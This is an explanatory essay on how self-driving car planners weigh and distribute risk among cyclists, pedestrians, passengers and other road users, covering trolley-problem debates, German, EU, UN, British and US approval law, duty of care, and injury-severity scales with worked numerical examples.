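# Priority rules for self-driving cars and other safety-critical AI where the law leaves harms open

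## What a priority rule is and where it acts in a self-driving car

A priority rule specifies which harm, or whose risk, an automated system should reduce first when it cannot reduce all of them. Hospitals have long used such rules, for instance when two patients need the same organ. Self-driving cars need them because a car can have several lawful ways to drive, some of which make one person safer while putting another at greater risk. Human drivers make these choices on the spot, mostly without noticing, whereas the designers of a self-driving car make them in advance for every car that runs their software.

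Most of the choices look undramatic. Suppose a self-driving car comes up behind a cyclist on a two-lane road while a van approaches from the other direction. If the car passes close to the cyclist, a wobble or a pothole could cause a collision. If it passes nearer the centre line, the cyclist is safer, but the van driver and the car's passenger are a little less safe. Each 10 cm of sideways movement shifts some risk from one person to another. The car can also wait behind the cyclist, which delays its passenger. Horasis' *The ethics of autonomous driving*, an online article, includes a similar question about whether the car should drive nearer to a single cyclist if that lowers the risk of hitting another car with four occupants.

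### From the sensors to the wheels

The software that makes this choice usually works in four stages. Perception turns the signals from cameras, radar and laser scanners into a list of objects with positions and speeds. Prediction estimates where each object will be over the next few seconds, and how uncertain that estimate is. The planner compares possible trajectories for the same few seconds, each a path with a speed at every point, and picks one. Control converts the chosen trajectory into steering, throttle and brake commands, and the cycle starts again a fraction of a second later.

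A priority rule mostly acts in the planner, so it depends on every stage before it. In 2018 an experimental Uber car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a street in Tempe, Arizona. According to the summary of the official investigation in *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (Chen, Chu and colleagues, 2026), the perception system detected her about six seconds before the impact but kept switching its label for her between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "unknown", and neither prediction nor planning produced a reasonable way to avoid her. A rule that put pedestrians first would have done little to protect her, because the software never settled on classifying her as a pedestrian.

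*An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) describes an unusually open planner, with published code. The planner generates many candidate trajectories and computes each one's risk value for every road user nearby. It sorts the candidates into four levels of validity, gives a penalty score to each candidate in the highest level that has any, and executes the one with the lowest score. It plans again after one time step.

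Designers can put a priority into this machinery as a hard constraint, a cost term or an ordering of rules. Geisslinger and his co-authors set a maximum acceptable risk as a hard constraint. In their example of a car behind cyclists, overtaking exceeds the limit but staying behind does not, so the car stays behind. The constraint is hard only while an alternative exists, because the car still has to do something if every candidate breaks it. In normal driving, the planner adds up cost terms for risk, comfort and progress towards the destination, and whoever sets the size of each term decides how much extra risk the car may take to save a minute. The Munich planner applies an ordering once no valid trajectory remains. It then ignores comfort and progress and minimises the risk cost alone, so no gain in time can justify any increase in that cost.

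The fourth place is training data. A neural network trained on recorded human driving learns to give cyclists whatever passing distance the recorded drivers usually left, without anyone writing a constraint or cost term for cyclists. Such a system still has a priority, but engineers have to infer it from the system's behaviour. Philosophers call explicit programming "top-down" and training "bottom-up", a distinction that matters in the dispute described below.

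### Harm, risk and weight

Harm means how badly someone is hurt if a collision happens. Geisslinger and colleagues put it on a scale from 0 (nobody hurt) to 1 (the greatest possible harm), and they use American crash records to estimate it as the probability of a serious injury. Their main input is each party's sudden change in velocity, which is the closing speed multiplied by the other party's mass and divided by their combined mass. If a 1,500 kg car hits a cyclist who weighs 90 kg with the bicycle, the cyclist's velocity changes by 1,500/1,590, or about 94%, of the closing speed, and the car's by about 6%. The cyclist is therefore likely to be hurt much more than the people in the car, and having no bodywork around her increases the difference.

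Risk is the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do. Risk varies along a trajectory, which lasts several seconds, so the Munich planner uses the highest value along the way as each person's risk. Adding the values would count the same possible collision many times. A weight is a number that multiplies one person's risk, or one kind of harm, before it is compared with others.

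A small calculation with invented figures shows how these fit together. It leaves out the car's passenger to keep it short. Collision rates are per billion passes.

| Distance from the cyclist | Cyclist: collisions × harm = risk | Van driver: collisions × harm = risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 m | 40 × 0.5 = 20 | 20 × 0.4 = 8 |
| 1.3 m | 30 × 0.5 = 15 | 40 × 0.4 = 16 |

Moving out from 1.2 m to 1.3 m takes 5 units of risk off the cyclist and puts 8 on the van driver. One way to combine the two risks is to add them, which gives 28 at 1.2 m and 31 at 1.3 m, so the car stays at 1.2 m. With the road and sensors unchanged, the designers could instead give the cyclist's risk a weight of 2 because she brings little danger to anyone else. The totals then become 48 and 46, and the car moves out, as it would at any weight above 1.6. A constraint that nobody may bear more than 18 units would also force the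 car out to 1.3 m, whatever the weights.

Waiting behind the cyclist would be less risky than either option in the table, but nearly every movement in traffic carries some risk of collision. A planner that accepted no risk would hardly move, a failure that roboticists call the freezing robot problem. Designers therefore have to decide how much risk is worth taking to get past the cyclist. Geisslinger and colleagues deliberately leave both their weights and their maximum acceptable risk unspecified. In their tests, they gave all their principles equal weight as an example.

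### The trolley problem and the case against it

Public discussion of these choices has mostly relied on a thought experiment. In Philippa Foot's original version, the brakes of a trolley (a tram) fail, and the driver can either stay on the track and kill five workmen or steer onto another track and kill one. Most people think that the driver may steer, but that a surgeon may not kill one patient to save five others with the organs, although the numbers are the same. The trolley problem was originally the puzzle of why these verdicts differ, but in writing about cars the name usually refers to the dilemmas themselves, such as a choice between hitting five pedestrians and swerving in a way that kills the passenger. *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles* (Keeling, 2019) defines such a dilemma by four conditions. The car must choose one of two actions, the outcome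 of each is known, each distributes benefits and burdens over at least two parties, and the interests of those parties cannot all be satisfied.

Engineers tend to answer that a well-designed car never faces such a dilemma. In *Les voitures autonomes ne choisiront jamais qui doit vivre et mourir* (2026), an article in the French car magazine Caradisiac, David Twohig, a former director at the robotaxi company Waymo, says that journalists and philosophers discuss the dilemma but engineers do not, because they design the car never to react too late. The same article reports a similar view from Volvo Autonomous Solutions. Zenzic, a British organisation for self-driving technology, adds that obsessing about trolley problems could hold back real gains in safety. The Tempe crash gives the engineers' view some support, because it involved a failure to recognise a person in the road rather than a dilemma.

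The claim about good design covers only the car's own mistakes, though, not other people's. Keeling describes a bus that swerves into the car's lane on a two-lane bridge. The car can either brake and hit the bus or swerve and hit the side of the bridge. Nobody seems to know how often anything like this happens. Freewheeling's blog post *Why Doesn’t the AV Industry Care About the “Trolley Problem”?* repeats an estimate that people drive 12 trillion miles a year worldwide. At that mileage, even one case per 12 billion miles, a rate the post assumes without measurement, would make 1,000 cases a year.

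Davnall (2019) makes a more technical version of the objection in *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem Using Risk Theory*. She argues that the physics of vehicles removes the dilemma, because when people are already within braking distance and the car is working normally, its best emergency stop is always the safest response. Lawlor (2022), in *The Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, reaches a related conclusion from moral and legal responsibility. He argues that the car should not swerve to avoid someone in its path unless it can do so without imposing risk on others, and he thinks even people who would divert Foot's trolley should accept this. Both may well be right about emergencies, but "brake and stay in lane" is itself a priority rule, since it leaves the remaining risk with whoever is in front of the car and protects whoever is beside it. It also doesn't address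 how much room the car should give a cyclist who is in no immediate danger of being hit.

The philosophers' objections would stand even if such cases were common. Nyholm (2023), in *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem*, restates arguments that he and Jilles Smids published in 2016, when the engineer Noah Goodall made a similar case. Trolley cases stipulate what will happen, whereas car designers work with probabilities and with harms of unknown size. Trolley cases also set responsibility aside. Teachers tell students who ask about prison to ignore it and say what is right here and now, but in traffic it matters a great deal who ran the red light and who owed whom a duty of care.

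The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich doubts that self-driving cars face a single moment of decision. He argues that a car will rarely face a dilemma when it is moving slowly enough to make a meaningful choice, and that at higher speeds it will probably lack the control to choose. He also objects that trolley cases are about what one person should do, whereas a society that licenses these cars has to agree on a policy despite moral disagreement. He thinks the hard questions arise in mundane situations such as crosswalks, and that extreme situations are a distraction.

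### Why the design question remains

Himmelreich's point about mundane situations counts against the engineers as much as against the trolley enthusiasts, because if the difficult cases are ordinary ones, good design cannot keep the car out of them. According to Chen and colleagues, Patrick Lin had already argued that how hard to brake, how far to stay behind another vehicle and how to get around cyclists are moral choices about how much risk different people bear. Geisslinger and his co-authors credit Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, in *The Trolley, the Bull Bar, and Why Engineers Should Care*, with the idea that risk changes the question from who lives or dies to who is put at what risk.

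Suppose a fleet of cars makes 100 million passes a year of the kind in the table. If the cars pass 1.2 m from the cyclist, the fleet can expect to hit four cyclists and two vans a year. At 1.3 m, it can expect to hit three cyclists and four vans. No single pass involves a choice between lives, but over a year the choice of distance partly becomes one, because it changes which people the fleet injures. The designers can know this beforehand without knowing who those people will be.

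Simulations suggest that real planners do shift risk in this way. In *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) ran 683 traffic scenarios with a planner that could minimise the risk to the car alone, the risk to everyone else, or a balance of the two. At one T-junction, the self-regarding version turned left ahead of another vehicle, while the other two versions stopped and let it pass. Across all scenarios, the balanced version put 7.5 to 8.7% more risk on the car than the self-regarding one did, and 8.4 to 22.3% less on each other road user. These percentages should be treated with caution because the other vehicles did not react to the car, and the researchers set by hand how uncertain other road users were about its next move. Geisslinger and colleagues also found, in 2,000 scenarios, lower risks for pedestrians and cyclists under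 their planner than under a selfish one. However, harm to other road users in the simulated crashes was similar under both planners, which they attributed partly to the small number of crashes.

None of this justifies the dilemmas themselves, which Keeling defends separately by comparing them to the ideal gas law. That law helps to explain real gases even though no ideal gas exists. His argument uses the standard theory of choice under risk, in which the car should take the action with the highest expected value. To calculate an action's expected value, the probability of each way the world might be (the pedestrian steps out, or does not) is multiplied by the value of what the action would lead to there, and the results are added. The probabilities account for uncertainty, but the values have to come from somewhere else, and trolley cases are useful for testing proposals for them.

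In one of Keeling's cases, a motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd on the pavement. The car can brake and let the motorcyclist kill the pedestrians, or accelerate into him, killing him and saving them. If avoiding harm were all that mattered, the car would have to hit him. Keeling thinks that braking is clearly permissible, and infers that the difference between doing harm and allowing it must matter. He concedes that trolley cases fail as direct instructions for a car in a crash, because they assume knowledge that the car lacks and explicit rules that a trained network does not contain.

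This seems a good defence of a fairly modest role for dilemmas. A dilemma can show that a list of relevant considerations is missing something, but it is much less useful for setting numbers. Someone might conclude from such cases that a cyclist's risk should count for more than a van driver's and still not know whether the weight should be 1.5 or 1.7, a difference that changes the chosen path in the table. Cases whose outcomes are known with certainty are also little help in deciding on a cap on small risks. But the need for a weight or a cap does not depend on dilemmas. A planner that never encounters a trolley case still has to pass the cyclist at some distance or wait behind her, and its designers determine which it does through a constraint, a cost term, an ordering or the data they train it on.

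## Find out what the law already decides

In some countries, the law already settles part of the cyclist example. German traffic law requires a car overtaking a cyclist to leave at least 1.5 m in towns and 2 m elsewhere, so both distances in the earlier table would be unlawful there. Designers can choose the distance only above that minimum, or in countries that have no minimum.

Traffic law applies to every driver. Automated cars also fall under approval law, which requires an authority to check a design before it is allowed on the road. After a crash, negligence law determines who has to pay. The clauses most like priority rules are in approval law, and the wording of several goes back to a 2017 German report.

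### Germany

In 2016 the German transport minister appointed an ethics commission on automated driving, chaired by the former constitutional judge Udo Di Fabio. Rule 7 of its 2017 report gives human life top priority over other legally protected interests, so a car should accept damage to property or animals if that spares a person. Rule 9 forbids distinguishing between people by personal features such as age, gender, or physical or mental constitution.

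The commission was much less clear about whether the number of people harmed should count. Rule 9 also forbids "offsetting" victims against one another, yet it accepts that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. It adds that people who take part in creating a traffic risk must not sacrifice people who do not. The members could not agree on a consistent explanation for these positions. One passage relies on a Constitutional Court ruling about hijacked aircraft, which held that the state may not sacrifice innocent people to save others. Another argument is that programmers do not know who the victims will be, so a rule that lowers everyone's risk equally is in the interest even of the people it later harms. The commission refused to conclude that a car may kill one person to save several, but it thought that minimising the number of victims might be permissible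 where several people are already in imminent danger. Rule 8 acknowledges that no standard rule for genuine dilemmas can be beyond ethical question.

Parliament adopted the less disputed parts. Section 1e of the Road Traffic Act, in force since July 2021, requires an accident-avoidance system designed to avoid and reduce harm. If the car cannot avoid harming one legally protected interest or another, the system must take account of their importance and put human life first. If the choice is between human lives, the system may not add any weighting "on the basis of personal characteristics". The Act does not include the ban on offsetting victims or a duty to save the greater number. A planner that minimises expected deaths and one that ignores the number of deaths could therefore both comply with section 1e as written. However, most German legal scholars think the constitution's guarantee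 of human dignity rules out offsetting lives.

Section 1f requires the manufacturer to make a binding declaration, both to the Federal Motor Transport Authority and in the operating manual, that the vehicle meets the conditions of section 1e (official text, Bundesministerium der Justiz und für Verbraucherschutz).

The detail is in an ordinance, the Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr's *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022), last amended in May 2026. One clause is known as the "Mercedes rule" because it responded to a Mercedes representative's announcement that the company's self-driving cars would put their occupants first. It applies when the car can avert a danger to its occupants' lives only by endangering the lives of people outside, and it forbids ranking the protection of those people below that of the occupants. For such cases, a designer who gives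 the passenger's life a weight of 1 could give the cyclist's a weight of 1 or 2, but not 0.8.

The same annex requires the car to avoid a collision only if it can do so by emergency braking, or by a swerve that endangers nobody inside or outside the car. This limit does not ban riskier swerves. More generally, section 3 of the ordinance requires the car to weigh the risks to all affected legal interests and carry out a manoeuvre that fits the result, but it provides no formula for the weighing.

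The ordinance requires a car that has to give way to keep a calculated time to collision of more than three seconds from whoever has priority, unless the manufacturer justifies and documents a different value. An authority may approve an operating area only if the cars do not endanger life and limb significantly beyond the usual risk of local traffic. This condition limits the risk the cars add but does not determine how they should distribute it. The conditions for the vehicle's own permit are stricter on paper, because its operation must not endanger anyone's life or limb at all. No car could meet that requirement literally, so the comparison with local traffic seems the more usable guide.

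### The European Union

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the approval requirements for fully automated vehicles across the EU, in wording close to that of Germany's law. In normal traffic the car must keep appropriate distances from other road users and "give the highest priority to the protection of human life". More specific clauses apply in emergencies. If the car cannot avoid a risk to one life or another, its software "shall not provide for any weighting on the basis of personal characteristics". The protection of people outside the car "shall not be subordinated" to the protection of those inside. The car's strategy "should" also take account of how vulnerable the road users are, but designers have to decide how much weight to give this. The annex containing these requirements has no rule on how many people are at risk or who is at fault.

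Both prohibitions appear under the heading of critical traffic scenarios, which the regulation defines partly by unexpected conditions of exceptionally low probability and partly by shortcomings in how the system operates. Passing a cyclist on a dry afternoon hardly fits either part of that definition. On a narrow reading, a car could favour its passenger slightly in thousands of ordinary passes and would have to stop doing so only in an emergency. A wider reading is also possible, because the clause on personal characteristics covers any unavoidable "risk" to human life, and every pass puts someone at some risk. Applying both prohibitions in all driving would be prudent, because a planner with one set of weights for ordinary roads and another for emergencies would need a sharp boundary between the two, and no such boundary exists in traffic.

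The regulation's general safety test also allows a car to shift risk from one person to another. A car must be free of "unreasonable risk", meaning that the overall risk to occupants and other road users must not be higher than with a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. Suppose that human drivers in a country without a minimum passing distance usually pass cyclists at 1.3 m. By the invented figures used earlier, this puts 15 units of risk on the cyclist and 16 on the van driver, or 31 in total. An automated car that passes at 1.2 m passes the overall test because it lowers the total to 28, but it raises the cyclist's risk by a third, from 15 to 20. An authority could object that 1.2 m is not an "appropriate" distance, but it could not base that objection on the comparison of totals. The manufacturer also defines the acceptance criteria for the remaining risk, taking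 into account accident data, the state of the art and the performance of competently and carefully driven vehicles.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amends these rules but leaves the priority clauses unchanged. It mainly concerns automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself. Manufacturers may now seek approval for unlimited numbers of such cars, whereas the earlier scheme allowed 1,500 registrations per vehicle type a year. A car that is parking itself may go no faster than 30 km/h and must "avoid all collisions" with road users or obstacles in its path. At parking speeds, lawmakers can require that nobody be hit and so avoid deciding whom to protect first. But the manufacturer specifies the safety distance and the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect and react to. The second specification could determine whether the collision requirement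 covers a crawling toddler.

### UN Regulation No. 185

Many countries approve vehicles under common United Nations regulations prepared by WP.29, a forum in Geneva. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that follows vehicle regulation, the forum adopted Regulation No. 185, on automated driving systems, at its session of 22–26 June 2026. The regulation covers cars, buses, goods vehicles and some light vehicles.

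The regulation is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified the countries in the underlying 1958 agreement on 30 July. Unless more than a fifth of them object within six months, the regulation will count as adopted and take effect immediately, around the end of January 2027.

The British government's consultation paper *Automated vehicles* (2026) quotes the regulation's general standard, which requires the system to be at least as safe as "a competent and careful human driver". This standard does not rank the people around the car. Two careful drivers could pass the same cyclist at slightly different distances and both meet the standard. Designers who seek approval under the regulation therefore need to check its requirements for critical situations, and the guidance on those requirements, before they treat any question as open. GlobalAutoRegs lists a version of the guidance dated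 13 November 2026.

Delegates have also begun planning a second phase of work. Japan has proposed reviewing end-to-end systems, in which a single AI model does all the driving, partly because outsiders can see little of how such a model makes decisions. This makes it hard to check, for example, whether a system obeys the ban on using personal characteristics. An inspector can look for age in a written cost function, but a trained network might respond to signs of age even if no line of code mentions age.

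### Britain

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the transport secretary to publish a statement of safety principles and to have particular regard to it when deciding whether a vehicle can drive itself safely. *Automated vehicles* contains the draft of 17 June 2026, which has ten principles and sets the minimum standard at that of a careful and competent human driver. This is higher than the standard of the average driver, because the average includes people who are distracted or drunk. The draft may still change.

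Principle 6 comes closest to a priority rule. A self-driving vehicle should aim to keep risk as low as possible for people inside and outside it, without a "disproportionate increase in risk" to any one group. If a risk arises, the vehicle should try to minimise the potential for harm. The limit on increasing one group's risk partly closes the gap in the European test of overall risk. If a car lowered the total risk from 31 to 28 by raising the cyclist's share from 15 to 20, a British regulator would have grounds to object on behalf of cyclists. But the draft does not define "disproportionate", so it is unclear whether an increase of a third, or of a tenth, would be too much.

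Results for separate groups of road users would at least make such a check possible. The consultation paper cites Waymo's claims that its American fleet had 92% fewer pedestrian injury crashes than human drivers, and 82% fewer involving cyclists and motorcyclists. On those figures, safety improved for every group, though not equally. Principle 6 aims at better safety for all and warns against increases in risk, but doesn't cover how designers should divide the gains.

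Principle 7 calls for consideration around people at greater risk, including children, older adults and disabled people. A car can follow it without breaking the European ban on weighting by personal characteristics. It can use age to predict danger, for example by slowing down near a school because a child may run into the road. The European rule forbids using age to choose between lives, such as by steering towards an adult to spare a child, and the British draft does not address that choice. Designers can easily blur this distinction in software if they carry out Principle 7 by giving every child's risk a higher weight, because the car will also apply that weight when it has to choose between a child and an adult.

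The government considered a numerical safety target but left it out because Britain will have too few self-driving vehicles in the short to medium term for statistically significant results, and because crash figures become available only after the authorisation decision. It also left explainability to other parts of the regulatory system. The draft principles alone would not oblige a manufacturer to disclose its weights.

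### The United States

In the United States, the states write traffic law and the federal government regulates vehicle safety. In 2017 the House of Representatives passed a bill called the SELF DRIVE Act, but the Senate did not. Other bills with that name have come before Congress since.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal vehicle-safety regulator, is updating its voluntary guidance on automated driving. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the agency invited comments from 31 July 2026 to 31 July 2027 on 15 possible chapters, including safety cases, driving competencies, crashworthiness and compliance with the laws of several jurisdictions. None is about who should bear a risk that the car cannot remove. This gives American designers more freedom than European ones, but less assurance that a court will later accept their choices. After a crash, a jury may judge those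 choices under state negligence law.

### What the texts leave open

The table below shows how far the texts settle the five questions a priority rule has to answer. It leaves out Regulation No. 185, whose detailed requirements need a separate check. The American row covers only the planned federal guidance.

| Jurisdiction | Human life against property | Inside against outside | Numbers of people | Personal characteristics | Fault |
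|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Life has highest priority | People outside may not rank below occupants | Designer's problem | No weighting between lives | Designer's problem |
| European Union | Life has highest priority | People outside may not rank below occupants | Designer's problem | No weighting between lives | Designer's problem |
| Britain (draft) | Designer's problem | No disproportionate increase for any group; the rest is the designer's problem | Designer's problem | Extra consideration for people at greater risk; choices between lives are the designer's problem | Designer's problem |
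| United States (federal guidance) | Designer's problem | Designer's problem | Designer's problem | Designer's problem | Designer's problem |

Numbers and fault are open in every row. The Ethics Commission discussed both in its passages on offsetting victims and on people who have no part in creating the risk, but neither passage became an explicit rule in section 1e. An open cell means that no clause written for automated cars provides the answer in advance. Constitutional, equality and negligence law may still limit what designers can choose.

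Designers also need to work out how the priorities in the filled cells apply to probabilities. "Life has highest priority" settles a choice between certainly killing a pedestrian and certainly denting a parked car. Designers still have to decide whether it also means accepting a certain dent to avoid a one-in-a-billion chance of death.

### Whether a duty of care fills the gaps

Negligence law requires every driver to take reasonable care not to injure anyone else on the road. Chris Gerdes, an engineer at Stanford University, and his colleagues argue that this duty already resolves most conflicts, including the question of when a car may break a traffic rule for safety.

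The argument is appealing partly because it seems to need no weights. A driver who owes care to both the cyclist and the van driver is not allowed to make one of them safer by being careless towards the other. If no passing distance is safe enough for both, she waits behind the cyclist.

The duty also gives a plausible answer when somebody else makes the mistake. Suppose a bus swerves into the car's lane and the only escape is a pavement with a pedestrian on it. The car should brake as hard as it can and stay off the pavement, because the bus driver's carelessness does not cancel the duty to the pedestrian. The German ordinance is consistent with this, since it requires a car to swerve to avoid a collision only if the swerve endangers nobody. Lawlor's view that a car should not swerve if this imposes risk on others leads to the same behaviour. A company would probably find such a rule easier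 to defend in court than weights it had chosen itself.

Traffic rules are a harder case. Suppose a delivery van is parked in the car's lane, beside a solid centre line that drivers may not cross. A careful human driver would check for oncoming traffic and go around. But the European regulation requires the car to follow the country's traffic rules, the first British principle requires it to follow traffic laws and the Highway Code, and neither states an exception for a case like this. German law leaves the decision to a person. Under section 1e, a car that could continue only by breaking traffic law must stop safely, and it can then propose another manoeuvre to its technical supervisor, the human responsible for overseeing it. The supervisor must approve the manoeuvre if there is enough data to judge it and it does not endanger road safety.

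That procedure works for a parked van but doesn't help when a child runs out and the only free space is across the line. The duty of care seems to give the right answer here, which is to cross if the other lane is empty. The European regulation arguably allows this, because it requires emergency manoeuvres that include evasive steering, which would achieve little if the car could never leave its lane. Since this is an inference from the text, designers would do well to write the exception down and agree it with the approval authority beforehand.

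The duty settles much less in ordinary driving. Suppose reasonable care means exposing neither the cyclist nor the van driver to more than 25 units of risk. Passing at 1.2 m exposes each of them to at most 20 units and passing at 1.3 m to at most 16, so both distances are acceptable and the duty gives no reason to prefer one. The earlier limit of 18 allows only 1.3 m, and a limit of 14 allows neither, so the car has to wait. The duty can't select a distance until somebody has set the limit, and courts tend to set such limits case by case, after someone has been hurt. Gerdes and his colleagues may well be right about most of the conflicts that people call dilemmas, but the choices a fleet makes millions of times a year are more like this one.

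The duty also doesn't rank people to whom the car owes it equally. In 1915 the German jurist Josef Kohler described a driver who can no longer stop and will kill someone whether he goes straight, left or right. Kohler thought that the law should certainly not punish him for choosing one direction over another. That is a reasonable way to judge the driver afterwards, but it leaves every direction equally acceptable, and a programmer has to pick one beforehand. If three people are straight ahead and one is to the left, a duty owed to each of them does not determine whether the numbers matter.

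A failure in the car itself causes a similar difficulty. If the brakes are failing because of a manufacturing defect, someone has already failed to meet the duty, and the duty is little help in deciding who should bear the consequences. The European regulation requires the car to stop in the safest possible place given its remaining braking and steering, but it does not specify for whom the place should be safest.

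The duty also covers the car's own passengers, which creates a conflict that shuttle designers are likely to face. Where no specific traffic rule applies, the European regulation limits horizontal acceleration, including braking, to 2.4 m/s² for vehicles with standing or unbelted passengers. Under the regulation, exceeding the limit might be appropriate in an emergency, depending on the risks to occupants and other road users. Suppose a pedestrian steps out 5 m ahead of a shuttle travelling at 30 km/h. Even with no reaction delay, a shuttle braking at 2.4 m/s² would hit her at about 24 km/h. Braking at 5 m/s² would lower the impact speed to about 16 km/h, and stopping in time would take about 7 m/s², which could throw every standing passenger to the floor. The duty covers both the pedestrian and the passengers, who have done nothing wrong, so the designers have to choose a braking force by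 comparing her likely injuries at each speed with the passengers' likely injuries from falling. The regulation contains no scale for that comparison.

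## Put different harms on one scale

To choose a braking force for the shuttle, designers have to compare a pedestrian's likely injuries with a standing passenger's. The shuttle's planning software compares numbers, so someone has to assign a number to each kind of harm. Crash records show how often people die or suffer serious injuries at a given speed, but not how many broken legs are as bad as a death.

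### From impact speed to the chance of death

Researchers summarise crash records in injury curves, which give the probability of a certain injury at each impact speed. Most use a logistic curve, which rises slowly at low speeds, climbs steeply in the middle and levels off near 100%. Rosén and Sander, in *Influence of impact speed estimation errors on pedestrian fatality risk curves*, start from this one for the probability P that a pedestrian dies when the front of a car hits her:

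P = 1 / (1 + e^(6.9 − 0.090v))

Here v is the impact speed in km/h and e is about 2.718. At 30 km/h the exponent is 6.9 − 2.7 = 4.2. Since e^4.2 is about 66.7, P is 1/67.7, or 1.5%. At 50 km/h the exponent falls to 2.4, e^2.4 is about 11.0, and P is 1/12.0, or 8.3%. Increasing the speed by two thirds makes the risk of death more than five times as high.

The curve is based on 490 German crashes from 1999 to 2007, 36 of them fatal. Earlier studies had put the risk of death at 50 km/h between 40% and 90%, because their samples contained too many severe crashes. Rosén and Sander corrected for this by weighting their sample to match national statistics. The estimate still depends heavily on the choice of data. *Logistic regression analysis of pedestrian casualty risk in passenger vehicle collisions*, which uses 104 Chinese crashes, gives a 26% risk at the same speed, about three times the German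 figure. The shape of the curve also depends on the choice of formula. *Pedestrian fatality and impact speed squared* (2017) fits French data with a formula based on the square of the speed, which better matches the energy of the collision.

The injury risk curve also depends on the vehicle. In *A modern injury risk curve for pedestrian injury in the United States*, Monfort and Mueller (2024) analysed 202 American crashes and measured the height of each vehicle's front edge. At 24 km/h, the chance of serious injury was 9% with a typical car and 11% with a typical pickup truck. At 56 km/h, it was 52% with the car and 91% with the pickup. A company that installs the same planner in a saloon and a pickup therefore needs a separate harm model for each.

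Both studies leave out children, and the German curve also leaves out people who were lying on the road. *Factors Influencing Fatalities or Severe Injuries to Pedestrians Lying on the Road* (Koh, Hitosugi and colleagues, 2021) found that 797 of 2,452 people lying on the road in Japanese police records died, and that even collisions at 10–20 km/h greatly raised the odds of death. The German curve gives a standing adult about a 0.4% risk of death at 15 km/h. A planner that applied this curve to someone lying on the road would badly underestimate the harm.

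### What the injury scales measure

Death is the easiest outcome to count, but most people hit by cars survive. The Abbreviated Injury Scale (AIS) grades each injury from 1 (minor) to 6 (maximum), mainly by its threat to life. Researchers usually record only the grade of a person's worst injury, called the maximum AIS or MAIS. "MAIS 3+" means that the person had at least one injury graded serious or worse.

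The levels only rank injuries by severity. A level 4 injury is worse than a level 2 injury, but not necessarily twice as bad, so a planner can't add or multiply the levels. To put the levels on a common scale, American agencies assign each one a share of the value they place on preventing a death. The shares below come from *Crash Cost Methodology 2025* (2025) by the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which regulates trucks and buses in the United States.

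| Worst injury | Description | Share of a death |
|---|---|---|
| MAIS 1 | Minor | 0.003 |
| MAIS 2 | Moderate | 0.047 |
| MAIS 3 | Serious | 0.105 |
| MAIS 4 | Severe | 0.266 |
| MAIS 5 | Critical | 0.593 |
| MAIS 6 | Maximum, treated as fatal | 1 |

These shares give a rough first answer for the shuttle. Under Monfort and Mueller's formulas, for a person and vehicle of average characteristics, cutting the impact speed from 24 to 16 km/h lowers the pedestrian's risk of death from 0.37% to 0.14% and her chance of surviving with a serious injury from 9.9% to 5.1%. If all those injuries are at level 3, the slower impact prevents harm equal to 0.0023 + 0.048 × 0.105, or about 0.0073 of a death. That equals two or three minor injuries, or a 7% chance of one serious injury. Braking at 5 m/s² is therefore worth it if the designers expect it to cause less harm than that to the standing passengers.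 A shuttle's front differs from a car's, so these figures are approximate, but the designers can now measure how badly people fall, which is the information they lacked.

The AIS omits much of what happens after the patient leaves the hospital. An injury that heals and one that causes a permanent limp can have the same level because they were equally life-threatening. Recording only the worst injury also gives someone with one broken thigh the same level as someone with several injuries of that severity.

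ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems, uses a coarser scale. It sorts the possible results of a malfunction into four severity classes. S0 means no injuries, S1 light to moderate injuries, S2 severe injuries that people will probably survive, and S3 injuries that they may not survive. The standard's guidance offers thresholds, such as a more than 10% chance of an injury rated AIS 3 or worse for S2, and AIS 5 or worse for S3. Engineers combine the severity class with how often the situation arises and how well people can control it to determine how rigorously they must develop the system.

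These classes are too broad for a planner. On the American curve, the chance of serious injury reaches 10% at 24 km/h, so hitting a pedestrian at that speed falls into S2, and hitting one at 40 km/h probably does too. The classes also don't depend on how many people are harmed, so a fault that could kill one person and a fault that could kill ten are both S3. And the standard covers only malfunctions, so it doesn't apply when a car passes a cyclist at 1.2 m because its designers chose that distance.

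### Death against lasting disability

Geisslinger and colleagues deliberately don't decide whether death is worse than an injury that limits someone for life. Their harm value, the estimated probability of MAIS 3+, includes both deaths and serious injuries. But not ranking them has much the same effect as counting them equally, and this can change the car's path.

Suppose one way of driving past a crossing leads to 100 collisions with pedestrians per million passes, all at 50 km/h, and another leads to 500, all at 30 km/h. The collision numbers are invented, and the injuries are calculated with Monfort and Mueller's formulas.

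| Per million passes | 100 collisions at 50 km/h | 500 collisions at 30 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 8.4 | 3.9 |
| Deaths and serious injuries together | 54.9 | 82.3 |

A planner that minimises MAIS 3+ drives the first way, and one that minimises deaths drives the second. The first way causes 4.5 more deaths but spares about 32 people a serious injury that they would have survived. The two ways are equally bad if such an injury counts as 14% of a death. American agencies count a level 3 injury as 10.5% of a death and a level 4 injury as 26.6%, so which way is better depends on how many of the survivors' injuries are worse than level 3. A designer has to choose between the two and could reasonably defend either choice.

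Health economists try to measure lasting disability more directly by estimating how much of a healthy year an injured person loses. One American method rates six kinds of impairment and multiplies together the share of function left in each. Someone who keeps 80% of her mobility and 70% of her mental function, with no other impairment, keeps 56% of a healthy year and loses 44%. Such figures depend heavily on who does the rating, because people who live with a disability often rate it as less severe than people who imagine it.

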